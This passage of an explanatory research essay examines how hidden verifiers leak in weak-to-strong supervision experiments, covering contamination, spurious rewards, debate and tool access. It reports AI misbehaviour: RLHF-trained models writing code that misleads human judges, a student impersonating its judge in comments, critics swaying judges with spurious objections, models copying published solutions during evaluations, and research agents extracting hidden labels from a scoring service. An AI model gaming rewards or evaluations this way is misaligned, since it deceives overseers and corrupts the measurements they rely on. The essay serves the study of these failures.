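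The artificial model is only weak evidence for the floor. As Rajput and colleagues acknowledge, a floor follows almost automatically once items in the blind region never enter the training data. Spillover in their model was also large ($\gamma$ was about 0.83), and a floor remained because the judge missed three quarters of the mistakes to begin with. With the same spillover, the formula predicts no floor for the hard MATH example.

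### People judging code without the tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the errors that human judges missed, using a student model that had trained successfully on an imperfect reward. The judges were ten university students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program and write their own tests, but they did not see the problem's test suite, which had 34 tests on average and served as the hidden verifier.

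Training directly on human verdicts would have required far more verdicts than Wen and colleagues could collect. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the suite. This reward imitated the participants quite well, with a correlation of 0.59 between the reward and a person's verdict, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts. However, because the two tests came from the suite, the training used part of the hidden verifier.

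After training, participants approved 14 percentage points more of the programs, although hardly any more were correct. On the problems the model got wrong both before and after training, their blind-spot rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Participants spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the wrong programs now tended to pass the few tests a person would think of. These programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so reading them helped less. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on the full test suite instead, more of its programs were correct, and the wrong ones misled people much less often.

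*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, casts doubt on parts of this after reviewing the code. It mainly criticizes a second experiment, in which the student model answered questions about long stories. The training code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the student lacked the information to answer. The reward model, which stood in for human judges, was not given the stories at all, so a student in that position could only learn to sound convincing. With the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training, with no sign that the student was exploiting the reward.

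The coding experiment has a milder form of the same fault. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might favour dense programs that people find hard to read. The critics did not rerun this experiment or repeat any of the human judging. In the forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the coding result. The original researchers reply there that cutting long inputs is common practice and that people in a hurry don't read whole stories either. The direction of the coding result is probably right, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of the jump.

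The experiment also shows that a judge's blind-spot rate can change when a student trains against it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove that a person can limit the risk of accepting a false claim by making a series of small checks. Their proof needs an upper bound on how often a false claim passes each check, and the bound has to hold whatever the model does. Some tasks have such a bound. For example, if a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1-in-50 chance of exposing the fault. A blind-spot rate from an experiment doesn't provide this kind of bound, because it is only an average over one student's mistakes. In this experiment, the rate rose above 29.6% after the next round of training.

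### Adding a critic

In debate, a second model attacks the student's answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the judge during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their student was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in a US mathematics competition for school students, and an answer matcher supplied the ground truth for scoring. In one condition, the student trained on the judge's verdicts alone. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution.

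Without the critic, the student's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The student had learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. With the critic, the student did not learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

The students' peak accuracies were close: 72.6% when trained with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with the matcher's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge-only student and the matcher-trained student. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is usually measured from the supervisor's own score instead. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems, which gives a PGR of about 0.76 with debate and 0.56 without.

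Even this comparison overstates how well the judge-only condition does, because finding its peak requires using ground truth to decide when to stop, which Burns and colleagues call cheating. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the stable accuracy more important than the 2-point gain, which seems right.

When the critic could write at any length, it produced long critiques that swayed the judge whether or not they were sound, and it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, in which the student's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

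Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did no training and tested only whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts. Their judges saw a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and a proposed answer, but not the tests or the solution. For comparison, the judges also ruled on answers that the student defended with no critic present. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic lowered the blind-spot rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in false rejections. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

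In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking. Without a critic, the judge in one pairing worked through the answer itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and mostly summarized what the critic had written. Five pairings are too few to separate these causes from general ability. The same researchers report in a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that the three successful pairings also improved on mathematics.

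Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic beats the judge before relying on debate. This is good advice for code, but the test requires ground truth, so on a task without a verifier we would have to assume that the result from code carries over.

### Tests that can reject but not certify

Many real tasks have only a partial verifier. For example, a program that fails one of a problem's few public tests is wrong, but one that passes them all may still be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models using only such partial checks and used the complete verdicts only for scoring.

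On three sets of programming problems, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. This share can be high even when the tests catch most wrong programs, if the student usually fails the task. On TACO, one of the three sets, the tests caught 88% of the wrong programs by a model with 4 billion parameters, a blind-spot rate of only 0.12, yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. These figures imply that about 94% of the model's programs were wrong. Out of 1,000 programs, 938 would be wrong and 62 right, and about 113 of the wrong ones would pass the tests, almost twice the number of right ones.

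Models were far worse than the tests at finding errors in their own solutions to olympiad problems. They found only 9–13% of the wrong solutions, a blind-spot rate of about 0.9. But when they reported an error, the solution was wrong at least 95% of the time.

Ordinary RLVR rewards every program that passes, so in the TACO example it would reinforce the 113 wrong programs along with the 62 right ones. Xu and colleagues instead treat a pass as no evidence either way and train only on the failures, making the rejected answers less likely. This doesn't show the model what to do instead, so they weaken the penalty once an answer has become much less likely than it was before training. They also multiply the penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed, so a problem on which every attempt failed has no effect on training.

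The main measure was pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% after ordinary training on the partial checks, and 52.9% after training on failures only. The difference grew with more attempts. With 512 attempts at each CodeContests problem, training on failures reached 67.0%, while ordinary training reached 48.5%, below the untrained model's 51.1%.

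The order reverses when each model gets a single attempt. The model with ordinary training solved 37.2% of the CodeContests problems, against 26.9% for the model trained on failures and 25.0% for the untrained model. The single-attempt result matters because pass@16 uses the hidden verifier to find a correct program among the sixteen. A user who has only the public tests can discard the programs that fail them, but still has to choose among the rest without knowing which are right.

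## What may the student already know before the experiment starts?

Withholding the checker's verdicts during an experiment does not remove what the student learned beforehand. The student may have seen the test problems and their solutions, which is contamination. It may also have trained on thousands of other problems with an automatic verifier and learned a standard of correctness that it can apply to unseen problems. Using new test problems keeps memorized solutions from helping the student, but it does not remove that standard.

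Neither is easy to rule out. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that using a pretrained model also brings in all of its training data, so users can never be sure that a large language model has not already been trained on a task.

### Testing for memorized solutions

One way to test whether a model has memorized a problem is to give it the beginning and see whether it can produce the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with several sets of maths problems, including MATH-500, a widely used selection of 500 problems from MATH. Given only the opening words of one MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as in the original, which is about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B produced a different question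 about divisors.

The table shows the share of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the text. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and LiveMathBench is a collection that its makers update with new problems.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
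| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, between the two AIME contests. This pattern is hard to explain except by memorization, although each AIME set has only 30 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

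The result depends on how much of each problem the model sees. Given the first 80%, even Llama completed the rest of the text for 17.8% of MATH-500 problems, presumably because the end of a problem is often easy to guess.

The test also detects only memory of the wording. A model that had read a paraphrase of the problem, or only its solution, could fail to complete the text and still know the answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tries to catch such cases by making the model answer without written reasoning and comparing its score with a reference score. It tested two OLMo models that, according to their technical reports, were trained on the MATH training problems. OLMo 3 got 22.1% of those problems right, against a reference of 17.0%, which gave a 99% probability of contamination. For OLMo 2, accuracy alone gave only 88%, although two other measures reached at least 99.5%. A gap of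 5 points over 700 problems shows that the model has seen the set, but not which answers it remembers.

This matters for the blind-spot rates that Rajput and colleagues measured, since their students were Qwen2.5 models and some of their problems came from MATH. If the student had memorized solutions, its error rate would be lower, but the blind-spot rate would change less because it counts only wrong answers. Memorization by the judge would distort the blind-spot rate more, because a judge that remembers the correct answer can reject a wrong one without following the argument. It would then look more reliable than it would be on a new problem.

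### What contamination does to PGR

Suppose the supervisor scores 50% on unseen problems, the student 58% and the ceiling model 70%. The student has recovered 8 points of the 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.40.

Now suppose that the student has memorized the answers to 30% of the test items, chosen at random, and the supervisor has memorized none. The student gets those 30% right and scores 58% on the rest, which makes $30 + 0.7 \times 58 = 70.6$. The ceiling model is a copy of the same model with the same memories, so its score rises to $30 + 0.7 \times 70 = 79$. The supervisor stays at 50%, and

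$$\text{PGR} = \frac{70.6 - 50}{79 - 50} = 0.71$$

The supervision is no better than before, but it now seems to recover most of the gap. Memorized items would also make a useless method seem to work. If the student scored only 50% on new problems, the same as its supervisor, PGR should be 0. With the memorized items included, the student would score 65%, and PGR would be 15/29, or 0.52.

If the supervisor had memorized the same items as the student, the three scores would be 65%, 70.6% and 79%, and PGR would be 0.40 again. The distortion comes from the difference in what the two models have memorized, and a large student has probably memorized more than a small supervisor. The experimenter could also score only the problems that no model can complete from a fragment. This would bring PGR back to 0.40 if the test found every memorized item, but it will miss some.

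### Why do random rewards help?

Prior knowledge can also make training look effective when the training signal is worthless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual algorithm for RLVR but rewarded its answers at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. If random rewards can produce this gain, a weak supervisor whose labels lead to a similar one may have contributed nothing.

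#### Clipping and habits

Shao and colleagues blame clipping, a feature of the training algorithm GRPO. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers, makes those with above-average rewards more likely, and makes the others less likely. With random rewards, these changes should roughly cancel out. But clipping stops GRPO from pushing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never holds it back, and the model drifts towards whatever it already tends to do.

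Qwen2.5-Math tends to write its solutions as Python code, even though it cannot run the code. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. This model's solutions are more likely to be correct when written as code, so increasing their share raised accuracy. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from the same rewards.

#### Memory and formatting

Wu and colleagues think the random rewards led the model to recall solutions it had memorized. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, which no training data could have contained. They trained the model on 700 expressions and kept 300 for testing. When the reward depended on accuracy, the model improved steadily and eventually outscored the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement.

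This is good evidence that the gain on MATH-500 does not carry over to every maths task. It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gain, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. For example, their answers have long decimals, so Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses.

Some of the gain on MATH-500 did not come from learning. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much worse when they wrapped the problem in the official chat template, the fixed markers that set off a user's message. Training mostly restored the score the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several reinforcement learning results on similar grounds, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a few worked examples in its prompt. They quote Shao and colleagues' finding that rewarding answers only for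 their format gained 16.4 points, most of the 21.4 gained with random rewards.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for where Qwen2.5-Math-7B stores memorized answers. As training on spurious rewards continued, the model became more certain of the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo became less certain of the answers and also worse at predicting the text. Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one and traced the recall of answers to layers 18 to 20. Scaling certain neurons there raised or lowered the model's accuracy on contaminated problems.

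That is the most direct evidence for recall. But they counted every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would also include questions it had learned to solve.

#### Strength at the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that random rewards can work without memorized answers, provided the model is already good at the task, meaning that at least one of several attempts is usually right. Their best example comes from KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles whose rules are meant to be independent of anything a model has read. On the puzzles about newly defined operations, Qwen2.5-7B could not complete a single truncated problem, so there was no sign of contamination. Random rewards still raised its score from 27.2% to 53.6%, though correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. On harder reasoning tasks, random rewards had no effect or made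 the model worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also think a model's strength explains its gains from random rewards better than memory does, and they reject the clipping explanation. When they repeated the training, at most 0.2% of tokens hit the clipping limit, and the model often improved with the limit switched off. They suggest that a strong model gains because most of its attempts are right, so random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers.

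Their mathematics doesn't fully support this. Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at a problem and $n$ of them are correct. Chen and colleagues calculate how much reinforcement the correct attempts lose, on average, when a coin replaces the true reward:

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. True rewards would have supplied the same amounts, so coin-flip rewards leave no net reinforcement in either case. The strong model loses less only because true rewards would have given it less. This explains why training on random rewards is steadier for strong models, but not why it improves them.

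Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by training two versions of OLMo 2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Both versions saw equally many wrong answers rewarded, so any difference had to come from the models themselves. The version from later in development gained 4.5 points with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9.

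The two versions came from before and after a change in the training data. Developers usually end pretraining with mid-training, when they switch from general web text to a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text. Mao and colleagues tested OLMo 2 at many points in its training on newly generated school arithmetic problems, so it could not have memorized the answers. At the end of general pretraining, it solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with true rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and training with random rewards raised it by 4.3. Soon after mid-training began, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight random-reward runs from this point ended between 59% and 77.5%.

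The effect was erratic. Random rewards raised scores by more than 10 points on average at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, and at one they lowered them by nearly 12. Even so, a model that gains 60 points on new problems from random rewards can't be recalling their answers.

#### A control for supervision experiments

Memory and formatting probably both contributed to the original result on MATH-500, though random rewards can also bring out a skill the model has but doesn't use. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, treats the explanation as an open question.

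An experimenter with a hidden verifier doesn't need to wait to find out which explanation is right, because in all of them the student improves without learning which answers are correct. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training on spurious rewards as a routine control. In a supervision experiment, this would mean training a second copy of the student on the supervisor's verdicts in shuffled order. Only the difference in improvement between the two copies comes from the supervisor's judgment.

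The control suits reinforcement learning better than the experiments of Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned their students directly on yes-or-no labels. Shuffled labels would teach such a student to guess. A better baseline for those experiments is a prompt containing a few correctly labelled examples. Burns and colleagues tried this with five examples and found that, on many of the seven tasks they tried, their largest models did about as well as with fine-tuning on correct labels. On those tasks, a few examples were evidently enough to draw out what the models already knew.

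### A standard learned from other verifiers

The GPT-4-series models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had very likely been trained on science questions similar to those in one of the test sets, which the researchers call pretraining leakage. Since people wrote much of the training text, the students had already been trained on examples of human-level performance on many of the tasks. A future model might have skills that no human text demonstrates, perhaps learned through reinforcement learning, and those could be harder for a weak supervisor to bring out. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic.

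An experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how a student could benefit from text without labels. Before training the student on reward modelling, they trained it to reproduce all the chatbot replies, good and bad, with people's preferences removed. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same preparation. They suspect some leakage here too, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies.

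#### A student that never saw a label

To see whether weak supervision works without this leakage, Burns and colleagues used images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that chose the right category for 56.6% of pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The students used DINO, a method that learns to describe images numerically without category labels. The researchers kept DINO's descriptions fixed and trained only a simple classifier to turn them into categories, using AlexNet's guesses on 40,000 pictures as labels. They tested the classifier on another 10,000 pictures.

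| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO with ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat their supervisor at a task for which they had never seen a correct label, so pretraining leakage probably doesn't explain all of weak-to-strong generalization.

Human judgment may still have influenced what DINO learned. It trained on ImageNet's own pictures, which people had collected to illustrate the 1,000 categories, so the choice of pictures already contained information about the categories. The better student also recovered a smaller share of its gap. The same happened in chess, whereas on the language tasks larger students recovered more. Two students are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the language results hold elsewhere.

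#### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

A student with no relevant knowledge would probably not beat its supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which a task has a hard part that is useful for many tasks and an easy part specific to that task. The supervisor never learns the hard part. The student already knows the hard part from pretraining and learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels. If the student trains on the labels for too long, it can forget the hard part.

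Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show how training on faulty labels can bring a student closer to the truth. In their mathematical model, a vector $w$ represents the student and $v_*$ represents the correct solution. Let $r$ be the distance between them, and let $L$ be the student's error as measured by the supervisor's labels. Near the correct solution,

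$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \ \ge\ \mu r^2 - \phi r$$

Training moves $w$ against the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, so when the left side is positive, a small step brings the student closer to $v_*$ on average. The constant $\mu$ measures the pull towards the correct solution, and $\phi$ bounds how much the supervisor's errors can distort that pull. The right side is positive as long as $r$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$, so the student improves until its distance from the correct solution is about $\phi/\mu$. After that, further progress isn't guaranteed because of the supervisor's errors.

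The inequality holds only if the student starts close enough to the correct solution. In this model, a student that starts from random values fails to learn even from correct labels, and pretraining brings it close enough. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo language model families and found that students began to beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining.

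The student can know about the task from pretraining without undermining the experiment, because anyone who supervises a strong model in practice will rely on its pretraining too. Knowledge that the student got from a verifier is a problem, because no student could have learned that way on a task that never had a verifier.

#### How a hint can be enough

Burns and colleagues used students that had only been pretrained. Such students are now less common, since most open reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), according to Gupta and Joshi. Developers also train models on solutions that another model wrote and a checker accepted. In both cases a checker has shaped the student's training, even if that training included none of the experiment's problems.

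In the invented experiment with coding problems, suppose the student has already trained on other coding problems with unit tests and can tell fairly well which programs would pass. The supervisor now labels new programs, and 60% of its labels are right. The student only has to work out that these labels are about correctness, rather than length or tidy comments, and doesn't have to learn from them what makes a program correct.

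If the student has already learned to judge correctness from a verifier, a few hundred bad labels are enough to pick out that standard. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time. A student that judged 400 programs perfectly would agree with about 240 of the supervisor's labels. A student that sorted them by an unrelated property would agree with about 200, and chance would rarely change that by more than 20. In real training, the student can match the labels even better by copying the supervisor's mistakes. But a student that settled on correctness could get close to the 80% ceiling, with a PGR near 1, on problems it had never seen. The high PGR would show that the student recalled its earlier training with a verifier. On a task that never had a verifier, the same labels would also have to teach the student the standard, and they might be far too poor for that.

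Mao and colleagues show how small the hint can be. They trained a mid-training version of OLMo 2 on random rewards and replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on the last line. The best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. Neither the rewards nor the questions could have taught the model any arithmetic. However, picking the best run requires ground truth, so a developer without a verifier could not rely on getting such a gain.

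Chen and colleagues provide the closest evidence on a student already influenced by a verifier. They tested a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, which was itself trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training with random rewards makes ordinary Llama models worse at MATH-500, but it raised this version's score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's strength. The verifier's earlier influence, through R1's outputs, would explain it equally well. Memorized test problems might also explain it, because they report signs of contamination in both R1 and the original Llama.

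A cleaner test would start with two copies of a model fresh from pretraining. The researcher would train one copy with RLVR on a separate set of coding problems, then train both on the same weak labels for new problems. If the copy with RLVR came much closer to its own ceiling, part of the PGR in experiments with RLVR-trained students would be due to the earlier verifier.

### Which remedies remove which knowledge?

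The simplest way to rule out memorized answers is to use problems newer than all of the student's training, including any updates after pretraining, and newer than the supervisor's training. New contest problems are scarce, since an AIME paper has 15 questions, and they may resemble old ones. The Lean-checked results of autumn 2026 would be new to any model that finished training before then, unless it could look up the solutions during the experiment. New problems don't change the student's standard of correctness, because a model that has learned from Lean's verdicts what a valid proof looks like can apply that knowledge to new theorems.

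Generated problems have the same effect, and their supply is unlimited. The program that generates them also computes the answers, so the experimenter gets a hidden verifier without extra work. But these problems are less varied, because they usually follow a few patterns. The results of Mao and colleagues also show that new arithmetic problems do not remove a skill the student already has.

Using several model families removes neither kind of knowledge, but it can expose a result that depends on one model's training data. Shao and colleagues recommend it because many of the surprising results came from Qwen alone. This helps only if the families differ in the relevant way. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorization in the later Qwen3 as in Qwen2.5. Llama does not always differ from Qwen either. In the experiment with random tokens, Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in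 Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 as in OLMo 2.

Open training data is the only one of these remedies that lets a researcher look for both kinds of knowledge directly. *Olmo 3* (2025) released the data for every stage of training. It also released a set of RLVR problems, after removing any that overlapped with the earlier stages, so that leakage could not explain the results. Such a search finds copies more easily than paraphrases. For verifier-shaped data, the researcher would have to know which solutions a checker had filtered, and then either train a model without them or use a checkpoint from before they were added. OLMo 2 at the end of general pretraining looks like a good candidate. Random rewards improved it only a little, while true rewards improved it a great deal, so if a weak supervisor produced a large gain, much of that gain would be due to the supervisor's labels. However, the general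 web text may still contain some checked solutions, and the results would be about a much weaker model than today's best.

The remaining option is to invent a criterion that no verifier has ever applied. An experimenter might make up a style rule for programs, write a checker for it, and hide the checker. The student can't have memorized the answers or learned the standard, because no one has trained it on that rule. But the rule has to test more than a familiar skill. KOR-Bench's operations were also newly defined, and Qwen2.5-7B still nearly doubled its score when trained with random rewards, probably because it already knew how to apply a definition. If the rule is unrelated to anything the student knows, the supervisor's labels can't draw out existing knowledge, and the student can at best learn the rule from the labels themselves. The useful cases are in between, such as a rule about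 which programs are easiest for a newcomer to modify. The student would have read plenty of human opinion on that question, as it would have for a real task without a verifier, but it would never have trained on the checker's verdicts.

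## How do tools and repeated scoring give the verifier back?

A student that has memorized no answers can still look them up or compute them during the experiment, and so can the supervisor, because current models usually work as agents that run programs, search the web and read files. An experimenter can therefore withhold every one of the checker's verdicts and still leave both of them able to work the verdicts out.

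### Rebuilding the tests

Suppose the supervisor in the invented experiment with coding problems may run code. It doesn't need the hidden test suite, because it can write tests itself. The hard part is knowing the correct output for each test, but for many contest problems it is easy to write a slow program that tries every possibility and gets small inputs right. The supervisor can run this program and the student's program on small random inputs and compare the outputs. If the student's program goes wrong on 10% of such inputs, ten tests catch it with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and fifty tests catch it more than 99% of the time. An agent can write hundreds of tests, many more than a person in a hurry would.

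Mathematics has the same problem. A student with code execution can count how many numbers below a million have some property with a few lines of code. Tasks that ask for proofs are safer, because a computation can refute a general claim but rarely establishes one. But if the student can run Lean, it has access to the verifier that was supposed to be hidden.

A supervisor that runs its own tests doesn't see the hidden verdicts. But if its tests nearly always agree with them, the experiment measures supervision of a task the supervisor can check, which is not what the experimenter set out to study.

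### Finding the answer online

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old test records for cheating in late 2025. One test, Cybench, consists of hacking-contest problems in which the model has to find a secret string. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a problem by using a solution published online, and one in which the older o3 did. Another test, SWE-bench Verified, requires the model to fix an old bug in a public code library. In two cases, o3 looked up a newer version of the library in which developers had already fixed the bug. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that these cases make up 0.3% of the Cybench records and 0.1% of the SWE-bench records, and note that the true rates may be higher.

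The answer may also be in the files the experimenter provides. A code repository keeps a history of changes, and some repositories in SWE-bench Verified included changes made after the bug. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, users of the benchmark discovered agents searching this history. In a few of its own records, CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes, but never the fix it was supposed to write.

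Leaks are much more common with exam questions, which circulate on revision sites and forums. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web. They used another model to check whether the pages it opened contained the answer. On MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams, the agent came across the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the others. Without the leaked questions, its score would fall from 87.3% to about 84.7%. The drop is small because the agent could probably have answered most of the leaked questions anyway. But in a supervision experiment where only the student can search and the gap is 20 points, 2.6 extra points would add 0.13 to PGR.

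Telling the models not to look for solutions is not enough. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute checked sometimes attempted forbidden shortcuts, and that online searches for solutions were common.

### Should the experimenter remove the tools?

Removing the tools closes these routes, but it can also make the supervisor much weaker than a real overseer. On MedXpertQA, a harder set of 2,450 questions, Tongyi Deep Research scored 28% without web search and 41% with it. A check for leaks showed that it had found the answer online for only 23 questions, though the check caught only 83% of leaks on a smaller set where people also looked for them. Even if the agent would have got all 23 wrong without search, they explain less than 1 point of the 12-point gain. So the agent gained mostly by looking up medical facts, as a doctor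 would. An experimenter who blocked web search because of those 23 questions would be studying a much less competent overseer.

Human reviewers can also run the code they are reviewing, so a blind-spot rate measured with a judge that can only read the code probably overstates the rate in ordinary code review.

In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it decided to run its coding tests entirely offline because models used the internet there mainly to install software. Its cybersecurity tests still allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites, since models also had good reasons to consult documentation. An approved list prevents leaks only if the sites on it don't contain the answers. Valyu, a commercial research agent, seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers when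 it answered 100 exam questions, but the leakage rate was 78% on questions written from PubMed articles.

The right choice depends on the task the experiment represents. If the coding problems represent ordinary code review, the supervisor should be able to run programs, and the experimenter should use the hidden tests only for scoring. If they represent judging a research plan, which nobody can execute, an interpreter gives the supervisor a kind of evidence that the real overseer would lack. Search is easier to deal with, because the experimenter can use problems without published answers or let the agents search a fixed collection of documents that doesn't contain them, as Wang and colleagues recommend. In unclear cases, running the experiment with and without the tool would show how much the result depends on it.

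### Nine agents and a scoring service

The people who design a supervision method can also receive information from the verifier. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the design work to AI agents. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find training methods that raise PGR. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, a kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had had little success.

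Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it could train models and run experiments. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. The researchers had removed the correct labels for the training and test data from the sandboxes. An agent could test a method any number of times by sending its predictions for the test items to a remote service, which returned the PGR.

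Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their PGR was almost three times the human figure instead of four times.

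One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the supervisor's labels, using the supervisor's confidence and the student's preference between the replies before any training. Bayes' rule combines these into a probability that the first reply is better, and the student trains on these probabilities. The method then repeats the estimate using the trained student's preferences. This procedure doesn't use ground truth, but the agents used the verifier's scores to decide which ideas to keep and develop.

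#### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods from the chat task to judging maths solutions and programs. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's judgment before training, which was much poorer for programs.

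The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the larger model's opinions poorly, because they only asked it to choose A or B without reasoning.

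#### What the agents learned about the labels

The agents also got information about the correct labels by running code and by using the scoring service. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But the researchers had not foreseen any of these methods, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

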